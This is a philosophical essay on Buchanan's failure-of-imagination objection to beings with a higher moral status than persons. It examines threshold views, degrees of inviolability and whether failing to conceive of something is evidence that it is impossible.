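# The failure-of-imagination objection to unrealised capacities in theories of moral status

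## What is the objection, and what is it aimed at?

A being's moral status is how much it counts, morally, compared with other beings. On many theories, status depends on capacities, meaning what a being can feel, think or answer for. If so, a capacity that no existing being has might confer a higher status than humans have. The failure-of-imagination objection is that nobody can say what this capacity would be, so nobody has a good reason to believe in the higher status. The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the objection its standard form in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2009), where he asked whether technologies that extend human powers could also change how much people count.

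In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), Nicholas Agar imagines engineers modifying a sheep until its mental powers match those of a human person. It would still have a sheep's body, but it could weigh reasons and keep a promise, and Agar holds that it should get the moral protections that persons get. Almost everyone in the debate agrees, including Buchanan. But if added mental powers can raise a sheep to the level of a person, this raises the question of why further powers couldn't raise a person to a higher level still.

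This example does not depend on species, and a related case shows that more clearly. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, discuss the philosopher Jeff McMahan's imagined "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires, perhaps by gene editing, the mental sophistication of a ten-year-old child. The superchimp is still a chimpanzee, but they think that, intuitively, we ought to give it the same status as the child. Anyone who agrees has accepted that a change in capacities can change a being's status even when its species stays the same.

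### Standing, status and persons

Agar takes his vocabulary from Buchanan, for whom a being has *moral standing* if it "counts morally, in its own right". An ordinary sheep has moral standing, since anyone who torments it wrongs the sheep and not only the farmer. *Moral status*, in Buchanan's sense, is comparative: of two beings that both have standing, one may count for more than the other. Clarke and Savulescu give a case in which a runaway trolley will hit a human being unless someone diverts it onto a side track where five sheep are stuck. Most people, they think, would call it permissible to divert the trolley, and perhaps obligatory. The sheep all have standing, and five of them still lose to one human. (Clarke and Savulescu use "moral status" a little differently, for mattering morally at all. What they call "full moral status" is, in Buchanan's vocabulary, the status of persons.)

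A *person*, in this literature, is a being with the capacities that give full and equal moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, full status involves a very stringent presumption against interfering with the being, for instance by destroying it or experimenting on it. Philosophers disagree about which capacities make a person. Buchanan uses a view derived from Kant, on which persons are capable of practical rationality (roughly, working out what to do based on reasons) and so can hold one another to account. A view that goes back to John Locke emphasises self-consciousness and a being's awareness that its interests persist over time. Agar notes that the sheep might need different modifications to become a Kantian person than to become a Lockean one, but he thinks his argument works for both accounts, and for any other that makes a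 cognitive capacity essential.

A *post-person* is a possible being with a higher moral status than a person. McMahan calls such a being a "supra-person". The term refers only to moral status, so having impressive abilities does not by definition make a being a post-person. Clarke and Savulescu define "post-humans" by their radically enhanced capacities, such as an IQ above 200 or telepathy, and the two sides disagree about whether any post-human would also be a post-person. Agar also distinguishes changes to a being's moral status from changes to its moral dispositions. A treatment that boosted someone's empathy might well improve her character, but it would not obviously entitle her to more protection than her neighbours have.

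The objection applies only to theories that base moral status on capacities. Someone who based full status on membership of the human species alone would have no reason to wonder about further capacities. But Clarke and Savulescu report that almost all attempts to explain the status of ordinary adults appeal to specific cognitive capacities. These include self-awareness and the capacities to will, plan for the future, care, and take part in communal relationships.

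The objection also does not apply to a capacity-based theory with a single level of status. Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, gives the same status to every "subject-of-a-life", a being with features such as beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future. Many animals qualify. A vastly enhanced human would too, but the enhancement would not raise their status. The objection therefore applies to theories which claim both that capacities determine status and that some beings with moral standing have more status than others.

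Such theories already face a well-known difficulty about human beings who lack the favoured capacities. Most people believe that humans with severe cognitive limits are as inviolable as anyone else, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for the greater good. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), McMahan recalls how philosophers took this belief as fixed and used it to criticise common beliefs about animals as inconsistent. Buchanan's objection concerns beings who would exceed the usual criteria for personhood rather than fall short of them, and a theory could handle one problem well and the other badly.

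### Three kinds of unrealised capacity

An unrealised capacity is one that no existing being has. The term covers several different things, and the objection is stronger against some of them than others.

The least exotic case is a much greater degree of a capacity that people already have. Agar imagines enhanced humans who do extremely complicated sums in their heads, or who take minutes to read and absorb all 20 volumes of the *Oxford English Dictionary*. No one can do these things, but we know what reading and remembering are, so we can easily follow the description.

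A capacity might also be new in kind and still be possible to describe. Nobody has telepathy, which is on Clarke and Savulescu's list, but anyone can say roughly what a telepath could do. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) makes a similar distinction when it defines robust human enhancement as the creation of people with "highly augmented or highly novel capacities". Its laboratory precedents are genetically modified mice with augmented capacities. Their memory, learning and problem solving are much better than those of unmodified mice, and some live up to 65% longer. Other modified mice have trichromatic colour vision, which ordinary mice lack and which seems more like a novel capacity. The people who study these mice understand trichromatic vision because they have it themselves, but nobody would have that advantage with a capacity that was new to every existing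 being.

A capacity may also be undescribed, meaning that we can say only that it would matter morally, and not what it would enable a being to do or how a being that had it would differ from one that didn't. Agar allows that some feats of enhanced minds might simply not have occurred to us, and he thinks that we could imagine them, at least in outline, once someone pointed them out. Other capacities might be beyond any human mind, however much help we had, and Agar thinks that the capacities of post-persons would be of this second kind.

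The capacities we can describe don't clearly raise anyone's moral status. *Weak transhumanism* (2023) considers an enhancement that lets someone run at 100 miles per hour and does nothing else. The enhancement is radical and easy to picture, but there seem to be no grounds for a serious debate about whether the runner now counts for more than other people. Telepathy and the twenty volumes are less clear cases, but again we know what the capacity is and can't see why it should raise anyone's status. Undescribed capacities have the opposite problem, because we have stipulated their moral importance without saying what they are. The defender of post-persons would like an example of a capacity that we can specify and whose specification shows why its owner would stand above persons.

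Unrealised capacities differ from potential in the sense familiar from arguments over abortion. Fetuses and infants cannot reason practically but may come to do so, and some philosophers hold that this prospect already gives them full moral status. Clarke and Savulescu doubt that anyone has explained how potential of any type could confer status, and they point out that an unfertilised ovum together with a sperm also has the potential to become an adult. Both sides of that debate agree that the capacity at issue, practical reason or something close to it, is important, and billions of adults have it. They disagree about whether a being can have moral status because of that capacity before developing it. With an unrealised capacity, it is still an open question whether any such capacity exists and whether it would matter if it did.

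### Buchanan's argument

Agar quotes Buchanan's article at length. The quoted passages, put in order, give roughly this argument. The numbering is not Buchanan's, and he seems to take the link in step 5 for granted.

1. A being has the moral status of a person because it has a certain capacity, such as the capacity for practical rationality or for engaging in practices of mutual accountability.
2. All who have the characteristics that suffice for being a person have the same moral status. Buchanan calls this the *moral equality assumption* (p. 347).
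3. Persons reason with very different degrees of skill. If they are nonetheless equal, what matters must be whether a being has the capacity. Past that threshold, how well it uses the capacity does not affect its status (p. 357).
4. So if someone's practical rationality increased, the result would presumably be "an enhanced person", and not a new kind of being with a higher status (p. 359).
5. A status above that of persons would therefore need a higher threshold of its own.
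6. Nobody has given an account of what that higher threshold would be like.
7. In the absence of such an account, the claim that there could be beings above it is "not convincing" (p. 363).

Steps 1 to 4 deal with the dictionary reader and everyone else who merely has more of a familiar capacity. They rest on the idea of a threshold and have nothing to do with imagination. A critic can ask whether the equality of existing persons supports a threshold that holds at every level of capacity above theirs. Buchanan's "presumably" suggests that he does not regard this part as a proof.

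The failure-of-imagination objection itself is the move from step 6 to step 7. Step 6 is a report on how philosophers have fared so far, and one good description would refute it. Step 7 relies on the principle that a claim of this sort needs an account of the thing claimed before it deserves belief. That principle isn't obviously true in general. People reasonably believed that something caused cholera long before anyone could say what it was, although they had sick people as evidence, while nobody has observed a post-person.

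An "account" here means a criterion. Buchanan wants to know what a being would have to be able to do to have a higher moral status than persons, rather than what life as a post-person would be like.

### Impossible, or only unsupported?

It is easy to confuse the claim that a status above that of persons is impossible with the claim that we have no good reason to believe in such a status, which could be true even if one is possible. Buchanan's readers have attributed both claims to him. *Weak transhumanism* reports him as arguing that no increase in moral status beyond that of ordinary humans is possible. Clarke and Savulescu instead read him as allowing that beings with a higher status may be possible, but thinking that no argument would convince us that any particular beings actually have it.

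Neither report exactly fits the words that Agar quotes. On p. 359 Buchanan warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence". This counts heavily against the impossibility reading, because it implies that our failure to imagine a higher status does not show that the idea makes no sense. Yet on p. 363 he is unconvinced that there *could* be beings with a higher status. That is a claim about possibility, and it is more general than any claim about particular beings who might one day ask for special treatment. The most natural reading lies between the two reports. Buchanan has not shown that post-persons are impossible, but he thinks that nobody has given us adequate reason to accept that they are possible.

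The difference matters because it changes who bears the burden of proof. Anyone who says that a higher status is impossible has to find a contradiction in the idea or a principle about moral status that rules it out. Agar gives a clear example of impossibility when he says that no amount of cognitive enhancement would enable anyone to prove that the square root of 2 is a rational number. Mathematics rules out such a proof, and our inability to imagine one adds nothing to the case against it. The nearest equivalent in Buchanan's argument is the threshold in step 3. Even if we grant it in full, it rules out only a higher status reached by having more of the same capacity.

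If the conclusion is only that belief in post-persons lacks support, the burden of proof shifts to the believer, and Agar accepts it. He says that defenders of a higher status must either describe the criteria a being would have to meet or explain why such criteria might exist even though we have so much trouble describing them. He takes the second course. But explaining why we would fail to describe post-persons if they were possible gives us no reason to think that they are possible. Agar concedes that our cluelessness is also compatible with there being no such criteria, and he argues separately, from the levels of moral status we already recognise, that higher ones probably exist.

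Clarke and Savulescu answer more briefly that beings with a higher status may be hard for us to conceive of, but the limits of our imagination don't show that such beings cannot exist. This is correct, but it doesn't rebut Buchanan, who said much the same himself (p. 359). It does rebut the claim that post-persons are impossible, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to keep the question open. Agar wants more than that, because he thinks that post-persons are possible and that minds better than ours would probably recognise them as such.

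### One phrase, two uses

Both sides can describe the situation as a failure of imagination, but they mean different things by it. Doubters treat the failure as evidence. People have tried to say what would give a being a higher moral status than persons, and Agar himself admits that their attempts seem only to add to the powers of persons without changing their status. Repeated failure is some reason to suspect that nothing would give a being higher status, and the strength of that reason depends on how capable the people who tried were.

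The defender attributes the failure to the limits of the people doing the imagining. Agar speaks of a "systematic failure of our imaginative powers" and argues that if a higher status rests on a cognitive capacity, beings without that capacity should expect to find its criteria hard to grasp. Although Buchanan is a doubter, his own use of the phrase is closer to the defender's, because he mentions the failure of imagination to warn against making too much of it. When he raises his doubt a few pages later, he says that an account is missing and does not mention imagination.

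The shared phrase also covers what seem to be two different failures. The first is that we cannot say what an undescribed capacity is. The second arises with the dictionary reader, whose capacity we can easily describe without seeing why she should count for more than the rest of us. Agar himself notices the second failure when he says that it is easy to imagine beings more intelligent than we are, but difficult to see how their intelligence could place them in a higher moral category. A defender who blames human limits has to account for both failures. It is fairly plausible that a mind might be too weak to grasp some capacity, but less clear that the same weakness would stop us from seeing the moral importance of a capacity we already understand.

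## Does personhood leave room for a higher moral status?

If Buchanan's threshold argument is right, moral status stops rising once a being qualifies as a person, so the dictionary reader has no higher status for us to see. That would explain why we see no reason to rank her above her neighbours, without supposing that human limits made our imagination fail.

Agar illustrates the idea by comparing personhood with wealth. Wealth has no upper limit, so a rich person who acquires more money becomes richer. Personhood, as Buchanan understands it, is more like a qualification, which a being either has or lacks. In a passage that McMahan quotes in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, Buchanan says that equal status "can accommodate many inequalities", including those in the characteristics that give people their status.

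The moral equality assumption gives the same status to all who qualify as persons. Agar counts post-persons as persons who also meet some further criterion, so they would qualify too. He follows Buchanan in calling the rest of us "mere persons". The assumption therefore rules out post-persons if it covers every possible person, but doesn't apply to them if it covers only the persons who now exist. Our conviction that people are equal directly supports the narrower principle, but Buchanan needs the broader one.

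### Strong and weak thresholds

The philosopher Thomas Douglas, who argued in 2013 that Buchanan had not answered the worry about post-persons, distinguished two kinds of threshold, and Agar adopts the distinction. A *strong threshold* is a point or region beyond which no improvement in the relevant capacities changes a being's moral status. Beyond a *weak threshold*, moderate improvements make no difference but much larger ones might. Buchanan's assumption, on the broad reading, requires a strong threshold, since a weak one is compatible with post-persons.

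Agar illustrates weak thresholds with a language school that uses a placement test to assign new students of Spanish to an introductory, intermediate or advanced class. The school treats two intermediate students alike even if their abilities differ considerably because one barely made it into the class and the other narrowly missed the advanced one. A student who is far better than both goes into the advanced class.

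Suppose the test is out of 100 and the intermediate class takes everyone who scores from 30 to 69. A visitor meets ten students with scores from 35 to 65, all of whom are in that class. She can tell that a gap of 30 points makes no difference within this group, but she can't tell whether the school has an advanced class, because nobody she has met would be in it.

Let *t* be the lowest level of practical reason that makes a being a person, and *h* the highest level that any human has reached. On the strong threshold view, moral status is constant everywhere above *t*. On the weak threshold view, it is constant from *t* up to some level *u* and may rise beyond *u*. If *u* lies above *h*, both views imply that every person who has ever lived has the same status, so we can't use the equality of existing people to choose between them.

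Simplicity might count against weak thresholds, which Agar admits are less tidy. A critic could add that it is convenient for the plateau to be just wide enough to include every human genius. But the plateau needn't end just above the human range. McMahan's supra-persons exceed us in psychological capacity by more than we exceed the highest nonhuman animals, so a second threshold could lie anywhere in the large gap between us and them. The rival view is also suspiciously convenient. It strikes McMahan as "too congenial to be true" that there is only one threshold, with all of us above it and all the animals below.

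The school example shows that a threshold doesn't have to be the last one, but it gives no reason to think there is another above personhood. A school has an advanced class because there is more Spanish to teach, and its teachers can say what that is. Nobody has said what would change at *u* that would call for different moral treatment.

Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de‑enhancer*, describes strong thresholds more broadly than Agar does. For Gray, neither new capacities nor improvements in old ones affect moral status beyond the threshold. Such a threshold would rule out post-persons completely. But the equal status of people who all have the same basic capacities is poor evidence for this kind of threshold, since none of them has a new capacity.

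### Why would more never matter?

Gray also reports an argument by Stan Husi, a philosopher who denies that even existing people are moral equals. Suppose a being has amount X of whatever property determines moral status. On a threshold view, lowering that amount to X − n can make a huge difference, because the being may drop out of the higher category, but raising it to X + n makes none. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to accept without compelling reasons. In *Are we truly equal?*, an article from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, he says that anyone who thinks that rationality above some amount matters must also claim that rationality above a further amount makes no difference.

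Gray uses Husi's argument to support Agar's weak thresholds, but it supports them poorly because a weak threshold is also asymmetrical. Someone who barely qualifies as a person would lose status after a slight decline but gain none from a slight improvement. Agar has to accept this to keep ordinary people equal, whereas Husi concludes that they are not equal. Agar avoids the asymmetry only for very large changes.

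The asymmetry also depends on where a being starts. If the threshold is 5, a person at 6 loses status by losing 2 points but doesn't gain status by gaining 2. Neither change affects the status of a person at 10. For an animal at 4, the asymmetry is reversed, because gaining 2 points raises its status and losing 2 doesn't change it. So the claim that losing points can lower status but gaining them never raises it is true only of beings above the last threshold, and the dispute is about whether personhood is that threshold.

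A good defence of the asymmetry would explain why crossing this particular line should matter so much and going further so little. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* considers and rejects one such defence. According to that defence, we ought to respect the choices of beings that can choose, but it makes no sense to respect the "choices" of a being that can't. So when a being gains the capacity for choice, there is something new to respect, whereas we already had reason to respect the choices of a being that merely gets better at choosing.

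Buchanan's preferred capacity, the ability to give reasons and act on the reasons others give, suits this defence even better. Two beings who both have this ability can hold each other to account. Even if one is much cleverer and wins more of the arguments, she still owes the other an answer.

This reply to Husi seems right about mutual accountability, but it doesn't show that accountability is the only thing that could raise a being's status. Ice melts at 0°C, and warming the water further doesn't make it any more liquid, but at 100°C it turns to steam. Someone who understood only melting would have no grounds for denying that another change happens at a higher temperature. The reply also assumes that accountability between us and the enhanced would stay mutual. According to Gray, Buchanan worries that they might be to us as bridge players are to people who can only play Go Fish, so that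 we could no longer meaningfully cooperate with them. Buchanan treats this as a conflict of interests between beings of equal status. But if we could no longer follow their reasons at all, it would be hard to ground our equality with them in an exchange of reasons.

Another response to Husi is to give up the flat plateau. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes a curve on which status always rises with capacity, but more and more slowly. The drawback is that existing people are not quite equal in status. Post-persons don't gain much either, because the curve is nearly flat at their level of capacity.

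### What respect requires

The philosopher David DeGrazia uses the name "Respect Model" for the view that sentient animals have some moral status and that all persons have a higher status, which they share equally. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that this view commits its supporters to ranking post-persons above us, although a theory built on respect for persons might seem to support Buchanan's position.

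Terrill grants Buchanan that full moral status is the highest there is, and assigns it to beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities. Beings with only rudimentary capacities have partial status, and rocks have none. If post-persons existed alongside us, they would by definition have a higher status than ordinary persons. Since nothing is higher than full status, post-persons would have full status and ordinary persons would have less. Terrill concludes that we would have only partial status, like sheep, though he allows for higher and lower ranks within that category. He borrows the bioethicist Sarah Chan's suggestion that our belief in our own full status is a convenient fiction.

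Most of this follows from the definition alone. Buchanan doubts that any enhanced being would be a post-person, and assuming that some would be does not answer him. Terrill anticipates this objection in a note, and replies that the Respect Model has a principled commitment to post-persons because it values capacities like theirs. He compares denying them their higher status to treating a brilliant mathematician as if she did not know basic arithmetic. But we can acknowledge the mathematician's brilliance without thinking that she has stronger moral protection than her students.

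Terrill also says, in explaining personhood, that it doesn't matter how well a being uses the relevant capacities as long as it meets the conditions. If so, it is hard to see how our practical reason could become "rudimentary" just because better reasoners arrived. Our ability to give and heed reasons, unlike being tall, doesn't depend on how we compare with others.

Terrill's conditional claim is more defensible. If some beings had capacities that really affected moral status, a supporter of the Respect Model could not refuse to honour them merely because we would no longer have the highest status.

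### How big a step can a threshold mark?

According to Terrill, Douglas credits the Respect Model with capturing the common intuitions that all persons have the same status, however much their capacities differ, and that every person ranks above every non-person. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that no principled view can keep both intuitions, at least if persons are to rank *far* above animals.

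The argument starts from a familiar worry about capacities that come in degrees. Wherever the threshold lies, a being just below it is almost exactly like a being just above it, and nothing seems to explain why so small a difference should matter. Buchanan answers that a threshold may have a fuzzy lower boundary and still leave clear cases (p. 361). The paper replies that a fuzzy region has its own edges, which raise the same question, and that vagueness is harder to tolerate when so much depends on which side of the threshold a being falls on.

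The paper's solution, the *moderate discontinuity view*, keeps thresholds but makes them matter less. Two beings close to a threshold but on opposite sides of it can differ only moderately in status. Any large difference must come from their distance from the threshold. In the paper's illustration, the threshold is at 5, a dolphin is at 4, a three-year-old child is at 6 and an adult without cognitive impairment is at 10. There is no principled reason to put the threshold at exactly 5, so the child should count only moderately more than the dolphin. If the adult and the child are equals, the adult also counts only moderately more than the dolphin. If the adult instead counts for far more than the dolphin, the adult must also count for more than the child. To keep persons equal, the paper gives up the claim that they have a much higher status than animals.

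One step in this argument resembles Buchanan's reasoning about post-persons. A defender of thresholds could say that any autonomy at all is enough for full status, so nobody has to pick a number. The paper's objection is that we have no principled account of which underlying abilities, and how much of each, add up to minimal autonomy. This is again an inference from a missing account, and a correct account might exist that nobody has found.

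The same reasoning applies to a possible second threshold, between persons and post-persons. If all persons are equal, a being just past this threshold could have only a moderately higher status than ours. Beings far past it could have a much higher status, but only if post-persons were unequal among themselves. So the moderate discontinuity view allows for a status above that of persons, but not for a class of equals who all stand as far above us as most people think we stand above sheep.

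### How could anything improve on inviolability?

Another difficulty for the idea of a higher status, independent of thresholds, is that many people think of persons as inviolable. If persons are already completely protected against being sacrificed, it is unclear what more a post-person could be owed.

McMahan answers that most people don't really believe that the protection is complete. They think it wrong to kill an innocent person, but they would accept it if it were the only way to stop others from deliberately killing a very large number of innocent people. He also thinks they are right to reject absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture. The mildest act that counts as torture is only slightly worse for its victim than some act that doesn't count. McMahan finds it arbitrary to hold, as an absolutist must, that the milder act could be right if it prevented a catastrophe, while the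 slightly worse one could never be right, even to prevent a much greater catastrophe.

His argument is a little awkward for anyone who believes in thresholds of moral status, because a slight difference in capacity can also have enormous consequences at a threshold. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* reports that McMahan, in earlier work, dealt with this by giving beings near the threshold an intermediate status.

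If McMahan is right, inviolability comes in degrees. Most people, judging by their behaviour, will sacrifice an animal for a slightly better meal, but will sacrifice a person only to prevent much greater harm to many others. We can measure a being's protection by the number of lives we would have to save to justify sacrificing it. McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that we may kill one innocent person only if nothing else would prevent the wrongful killing of about 1,000 others. He then imagines supra-persons, who have far greater psychological capacities than we do, a greater capacity for well-being, and longer lives. It does not seem implausible to him that we could kill one ordinary person to save somewhat fewer supra-persons, perhaps 950 or 900. To justify sacrificing one supra-person, we might have to save 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

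These figures show that it makes sense to call a being more inviolable than a person. They are weaker evidence that supra-persons would have a higher moral *status*, because McMahan has also given them more to lose. A rough calculation, not McMahan's, separates the effect of status from the effect of having more to lose. If 900 supra-persons are worth as much as 1,000 ordinary people when we decide whom to save, then each supra-person's life counts for 1,000 ÷ 900, or about 1.11, ordinary lives. Suppose that this is entirely because their lives contain more, and that everyone has the same moral status. Suppose also that the number of lives needed to justify a killing rises in proportion to what the victim loses. Justifying the killing of a supra-person would then require saving 1.11 × 1,000, or about 1,110, ordinary people.

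| Victim | Lives saved | McMahan's figure | Figure if only interests differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Persons | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One person | Supra-persons | 950 or 900 | 900 |
| One supra-person | Persons | 1,100 or 2,000 | about 1,110 |
| One supra-person | Supra-persons | none | 1,000 |

So McMahan's figure of 1,100 requires no difference in status. Someone who thought all sentient beings have the same status and differ only in their interests could accept it. If the figure is 2,000 instead, a supra-person has about 1.8 times the protection that its larger interests explain, and a higher status would account for the rest. Even this difference is modest by the standards of the moderate discontinuity view, on which the interests of a being just above a threshold can count twice as much as those of a being just below it.

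Gray takes McMahan's view to imply that we could sacrifice several ordinary people for a single supra-person, but McMahan's figures don't support this. A supra-person's life would have to count for as much as about 1,000 ordinary lives to justify killing even one person, and on his figures it counts for slightly more than one. Douglas accepts that post-persons might leave ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm, but argues that this need not make the overall distribution of immunity across beings worse.

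An absolutist could reject McMahan's whole approach and insist that saving lives, however many, never justifies killing a person. But protection against sacrifice is only part of moral status. Agar's account also includes entitlements to beneficial treatment, so a post-person might have a stronger claim than a person to the last place in a lifeboat, even though it would be wrong to kill either of them.

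McMahan concludes that there is "some plausibility, and no incoherence" in the idea of a second threshold, above which beings would be harder to sacrifice than we are. But he suspects Buchanan is right that enhancing the capacities we already have would not be enough to cross it. He says people generally agree that our higher status doesn't come from having more of something animals also have. If our status rests on a psychological capacity, that capacity now differs in kind from anything animals have, even if it developed gradually from theirs. By analogy, a second threshold would require a capacity that differs in kind from any of ours. Neither weak thresholds nor degrees of inviolability give us a reason to think such a capacity is possible. McMahan thinks enhancement might produce one, but he admits that it is difficult to imagine what it would be and that his speculations about supra-persons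 prove nothing.

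## When is failing to imagine something evidence against it?

McMahan finds it hard to imagine a capacity that would put its owners above us, and Buchanan points out that nobody has given an account of one. How much this counts against such a capacity depends on what sort of failure it is. In *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), Stephen Yablo says that a claim is conceivable for someone if she can imagine a world that she takes to make it true, and inconceivable if she takes every world she can imagine to make it false. Many claims are neither. Yablo calls a claim undecidable for her if she can't imagine a world that she takes to make it true but can imagine worlds that she doesn't take to make it false.

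A married bachelor is inconceivable, because we can tell that no world we imagine contains one. We can't tell this about a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. When Yablo wrote, nobody had proved the conjecture or found a counterexample. We can picture a computer printing a huge even number with the word "counterexample" beside it, but then we have pictured only a printout, and we can't tell whether the number really is a counterexample.

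The claim that some capacity would raise its owner above persons is much more like the mathematical case. We can imagine a world of beings with astonishing powers and still be unable to tell whether any of them has a higher status than ours. Someone who already accepts a strong threshold will say that none does, but they are relying on the threshold, not on a failure to imagine anything. If the capacity is left undescribed, we don't even have a definite situation to judge. So in Yablo's terms, post-persons are undecidable for us rather than inconceivable.

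Murphy (2006), in *Reliability Connections Between Conceivability and Inconceivability*, describes a less strict sense of "inconceivable", in which someone finds a claim inconceivable when she tries to imagine a situation that would make it true, fails, and therefore believes that it is impossible. Even in this sense, failing to imagine the situation is not enough, since she must also conclude that the claim is impossible. Murphy notes that many claims probably lead to no verdict.

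Murphy's main argument is that people could be reliable when they judge something possible because they can conceive of it, but unreliable when they judge something impossible because they can't. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone considers 100 claims, 70 of them possible and 30 impossible. She can conceive of 50 of the possible ones and 10 of the impossible ones. If she calls everything she can conceive of possible, she is right 50 times out of 60. If she calls the rest impossible, she is right only 20 times out of 40. So a good record of judging things possible doesn't show that our failures to imagine things are a reliable guide to what is impossible. He also thinks we should assess reliability one subject at a time, just as we don't conclude from someone's poor colour vision that she is bad at judging shapes.

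### First appearances and ideal reflection

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes prima facie conceivability from ideal conceivability. A claim is prima facie conceivable for someone if she finds, after some thought, that it passes whatever test she is using. It is ideally conceivable if it passes and no better reasoning could overturn the result. Even excellent thinkers can find a claim prima facie conceivable when it is not ideally conceivable. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, had good reasons for accepting a set of all sets, and they survived a great deal of reflection before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction.

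Better reasoning could also let someone conceive of something that no one before her could conceive of. Philosophers' failure to describe something since 2009 is a fact about its prima facie conceivability, but possibility is more plausibly connected with ideal conceivability. We have no independent way to find out what ideal reflection would show. Chalmers doubts that we can even define ideal reflection by appeal to an ideal reasoner, because for every possible reasoner there may be a better one.

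Chalmers also distinguishes negative conceivability, which requires only that we can't rule a claim out, from positive conceivability, which requires us to imagine a situation in which the claim is true. Post-persons are negatively conceivable, since nobody has found a contradiction in the idea. This is weak evidence that they are possible, because nobody has found a contradiction in the opposite view either. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles hold in every possible world if they hold at all. If so, either some possible capacity would confer a higher status or none could, and one of these views is necessarily false even though neither contains an obvious contradiction.

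*Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) reports the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's good comparison for this mistake. Suppose an accurate map marks some uninhabitable islands, but not necessarily all of them. It would be silly to conclude that people could live on every unmarked island. Similarly, a contradiction shows that something is impossible, but our failure to find one doesn't show that it is possible.

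### Possibilities far from everyday life

Van Inwagen thinks we know many ordinary possibilities, such as that a table could have been two feet to the left. He denies that we can know about possibilities remote from everyday life, and he compares philosophers who claim to know them with people who judge distances by eye. Judging by eye works well for nearby objects, but before the rise of science people judged the distances of the sun and stars this way too, just as confidently, and were badly wrong.

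One of Van Inwagen's examples is transparent iron. We might imagine a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize for making it and holds up what looks like a sheet of glass. But we haven't imagined how iron could let light through, and as *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* points out, the same scene would fit a practical joke or a fraud. Van Inwagen thinks we would need to imagine the iron in the kind of structural detail that physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity.

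Attempts to imagine post-persons easily go wrong in the same way. We might picture a conference where humans, after years of discussion with enhanced beings, agree that these beings have a higher moral status. This scene includes people who believe in a higher status, but nothing about the enhanced beings that would make the belief true. The humans might be right, but flattery or fear might also have persuaded them.

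Another of van Inwagen's examples is even closer to an undescribed capacity. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's *Moderate Modal Skepticism* lists, among the things he thinks we can't know to be possible, a pure colour in addition to red, yellow, green and blue. We can say that it would be a colour other than the ones we know, but we can't say what it would look like. It would be rash to infer from this either that such a colour is possible or that it is impossible.

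Van Inwagen's scepticism applies to claims of impossibility as well as possibility. According to Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, he says that we can't know *whether* such things are possible, although his argument covers only the ways we might learn that they are. We could still learn that something is impossible by deriving a contradiction from it. On this view, a believer in post-persons can't learn that they are possible by imagining a conference, and a doubter can't learn that they are impossible by failing to imagine the relevant capacity. Buchanan's modest conclusion still stands, but so would an equally modest conclusion about the case against a higher status.

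Van Inwagen also argues that premises about remote possibilities lead to stalemates, because an opponent can always find one that looks just as good. His own example concerns whether I could exist without anything material, or without anything immaterial. It is easy to construct a similar pair for moral status, if we assume again that basic moral principles are necessary:

- It is possible that some being has a higher moral status than persons. So it is not a necessary principle that persons have the highest status there could be, and since such a principle would be necessary if it were true, it is false.
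- It is possible that, as a matter of basic moral principle, persons have the highest status there could be. Since such a principle would be necessary if it were true, it is true, and no being could have a higher status.

At most one of these premises can be true, although both sound harmless. If someone gives "surely it's at least possible" as a reason to believe in post-persons, an opponent can give the same reason for the opposite conclusion.

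But van Inwagen may demand too much. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that the same argument would threaten everyday judgements, because nobody who says that the table could have been elsewhere has imagined the scene in nearly complete detail. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri attack a different assumption, which van Inwagen takes from Yablo, that we learn what is possible by imagining whole possible worlds. They think it far from obvious that there are any such worlds. But they also find a way to defend a weaker scepticism than his, which they think is strong enough to support his advice about how to do philosophy.

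A more moderate position is that imagination gives us some evidence even about unusual possibilities, unless we have a particular reason to distrust it. *Modal scepticism* (Hartl 2016) defends a view of this kind. It holds that conceivability and careful analogy are both reliable guides to possibility, and that justification comes in degrees. On this view, imagining something is a reason to think it possible. As Murphy's argument shows, it doesn't follow that failing to imagine something is an equally good reason to think it impossible.

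### Antipodes and action at a distance

John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that what we can conceive depends mostly on our habits and past experience, and has very little to do with what is possible. He recalled that educated people had once rejected the antipodes, the idea that people live on the opposite side of the earth, because they couldn't conceive of anyone standing there without falling off. Later, many of Newton's contemporaries rejected gravity because they couldn't conceive of one body acting on another at a distance with nothing in between to carry the action. Newton himself found such action absurd. By Mill's time, schoolchildren accepted both ideas without difficulty.

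Mill was arguing against William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science, who held that we recognise a necessary truth by being unable to conceive of its opposite. Whewell replied that this inability counts only when our ideas of the subject are clear and distinct. On this view, the people who rejected the antipodes aren't counterexamples, because they had a confused idea of "down". They thought it was one direction in space, the same for everyone, when it is the direction towards the centre of the earth. Once they understood this, they no longer had difficulty conceiving of the antipodes.

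This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the test hard to use, because confused people often think their ideas are clear. Whewell also thought that scientists acquire clear ideas gradually, so laws that once took great effort to discover come to seem as though they couldn't have been otherwise. Mill saw this as support for his own explanation, since we would expect the same thing if familiarity made the alternatives hard to conceive.

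Our failure to imagine post-persons is weak evidence against their possibility on either Mill's view or Whewell's. Mill would say that we have only ever met beings whose status is no higher than a person's, so we should expect to have trouble imagining a higher one. Whewell would ask whether we have a clear idea of what gives a being moral status. We don't seem to, since philosophers disagree about whether it is practical reason, self-consciousness, or something else. If we are unsure why persons rank above sheep, we can't confidently say that nothing could rank above persons for the same sort of reason.

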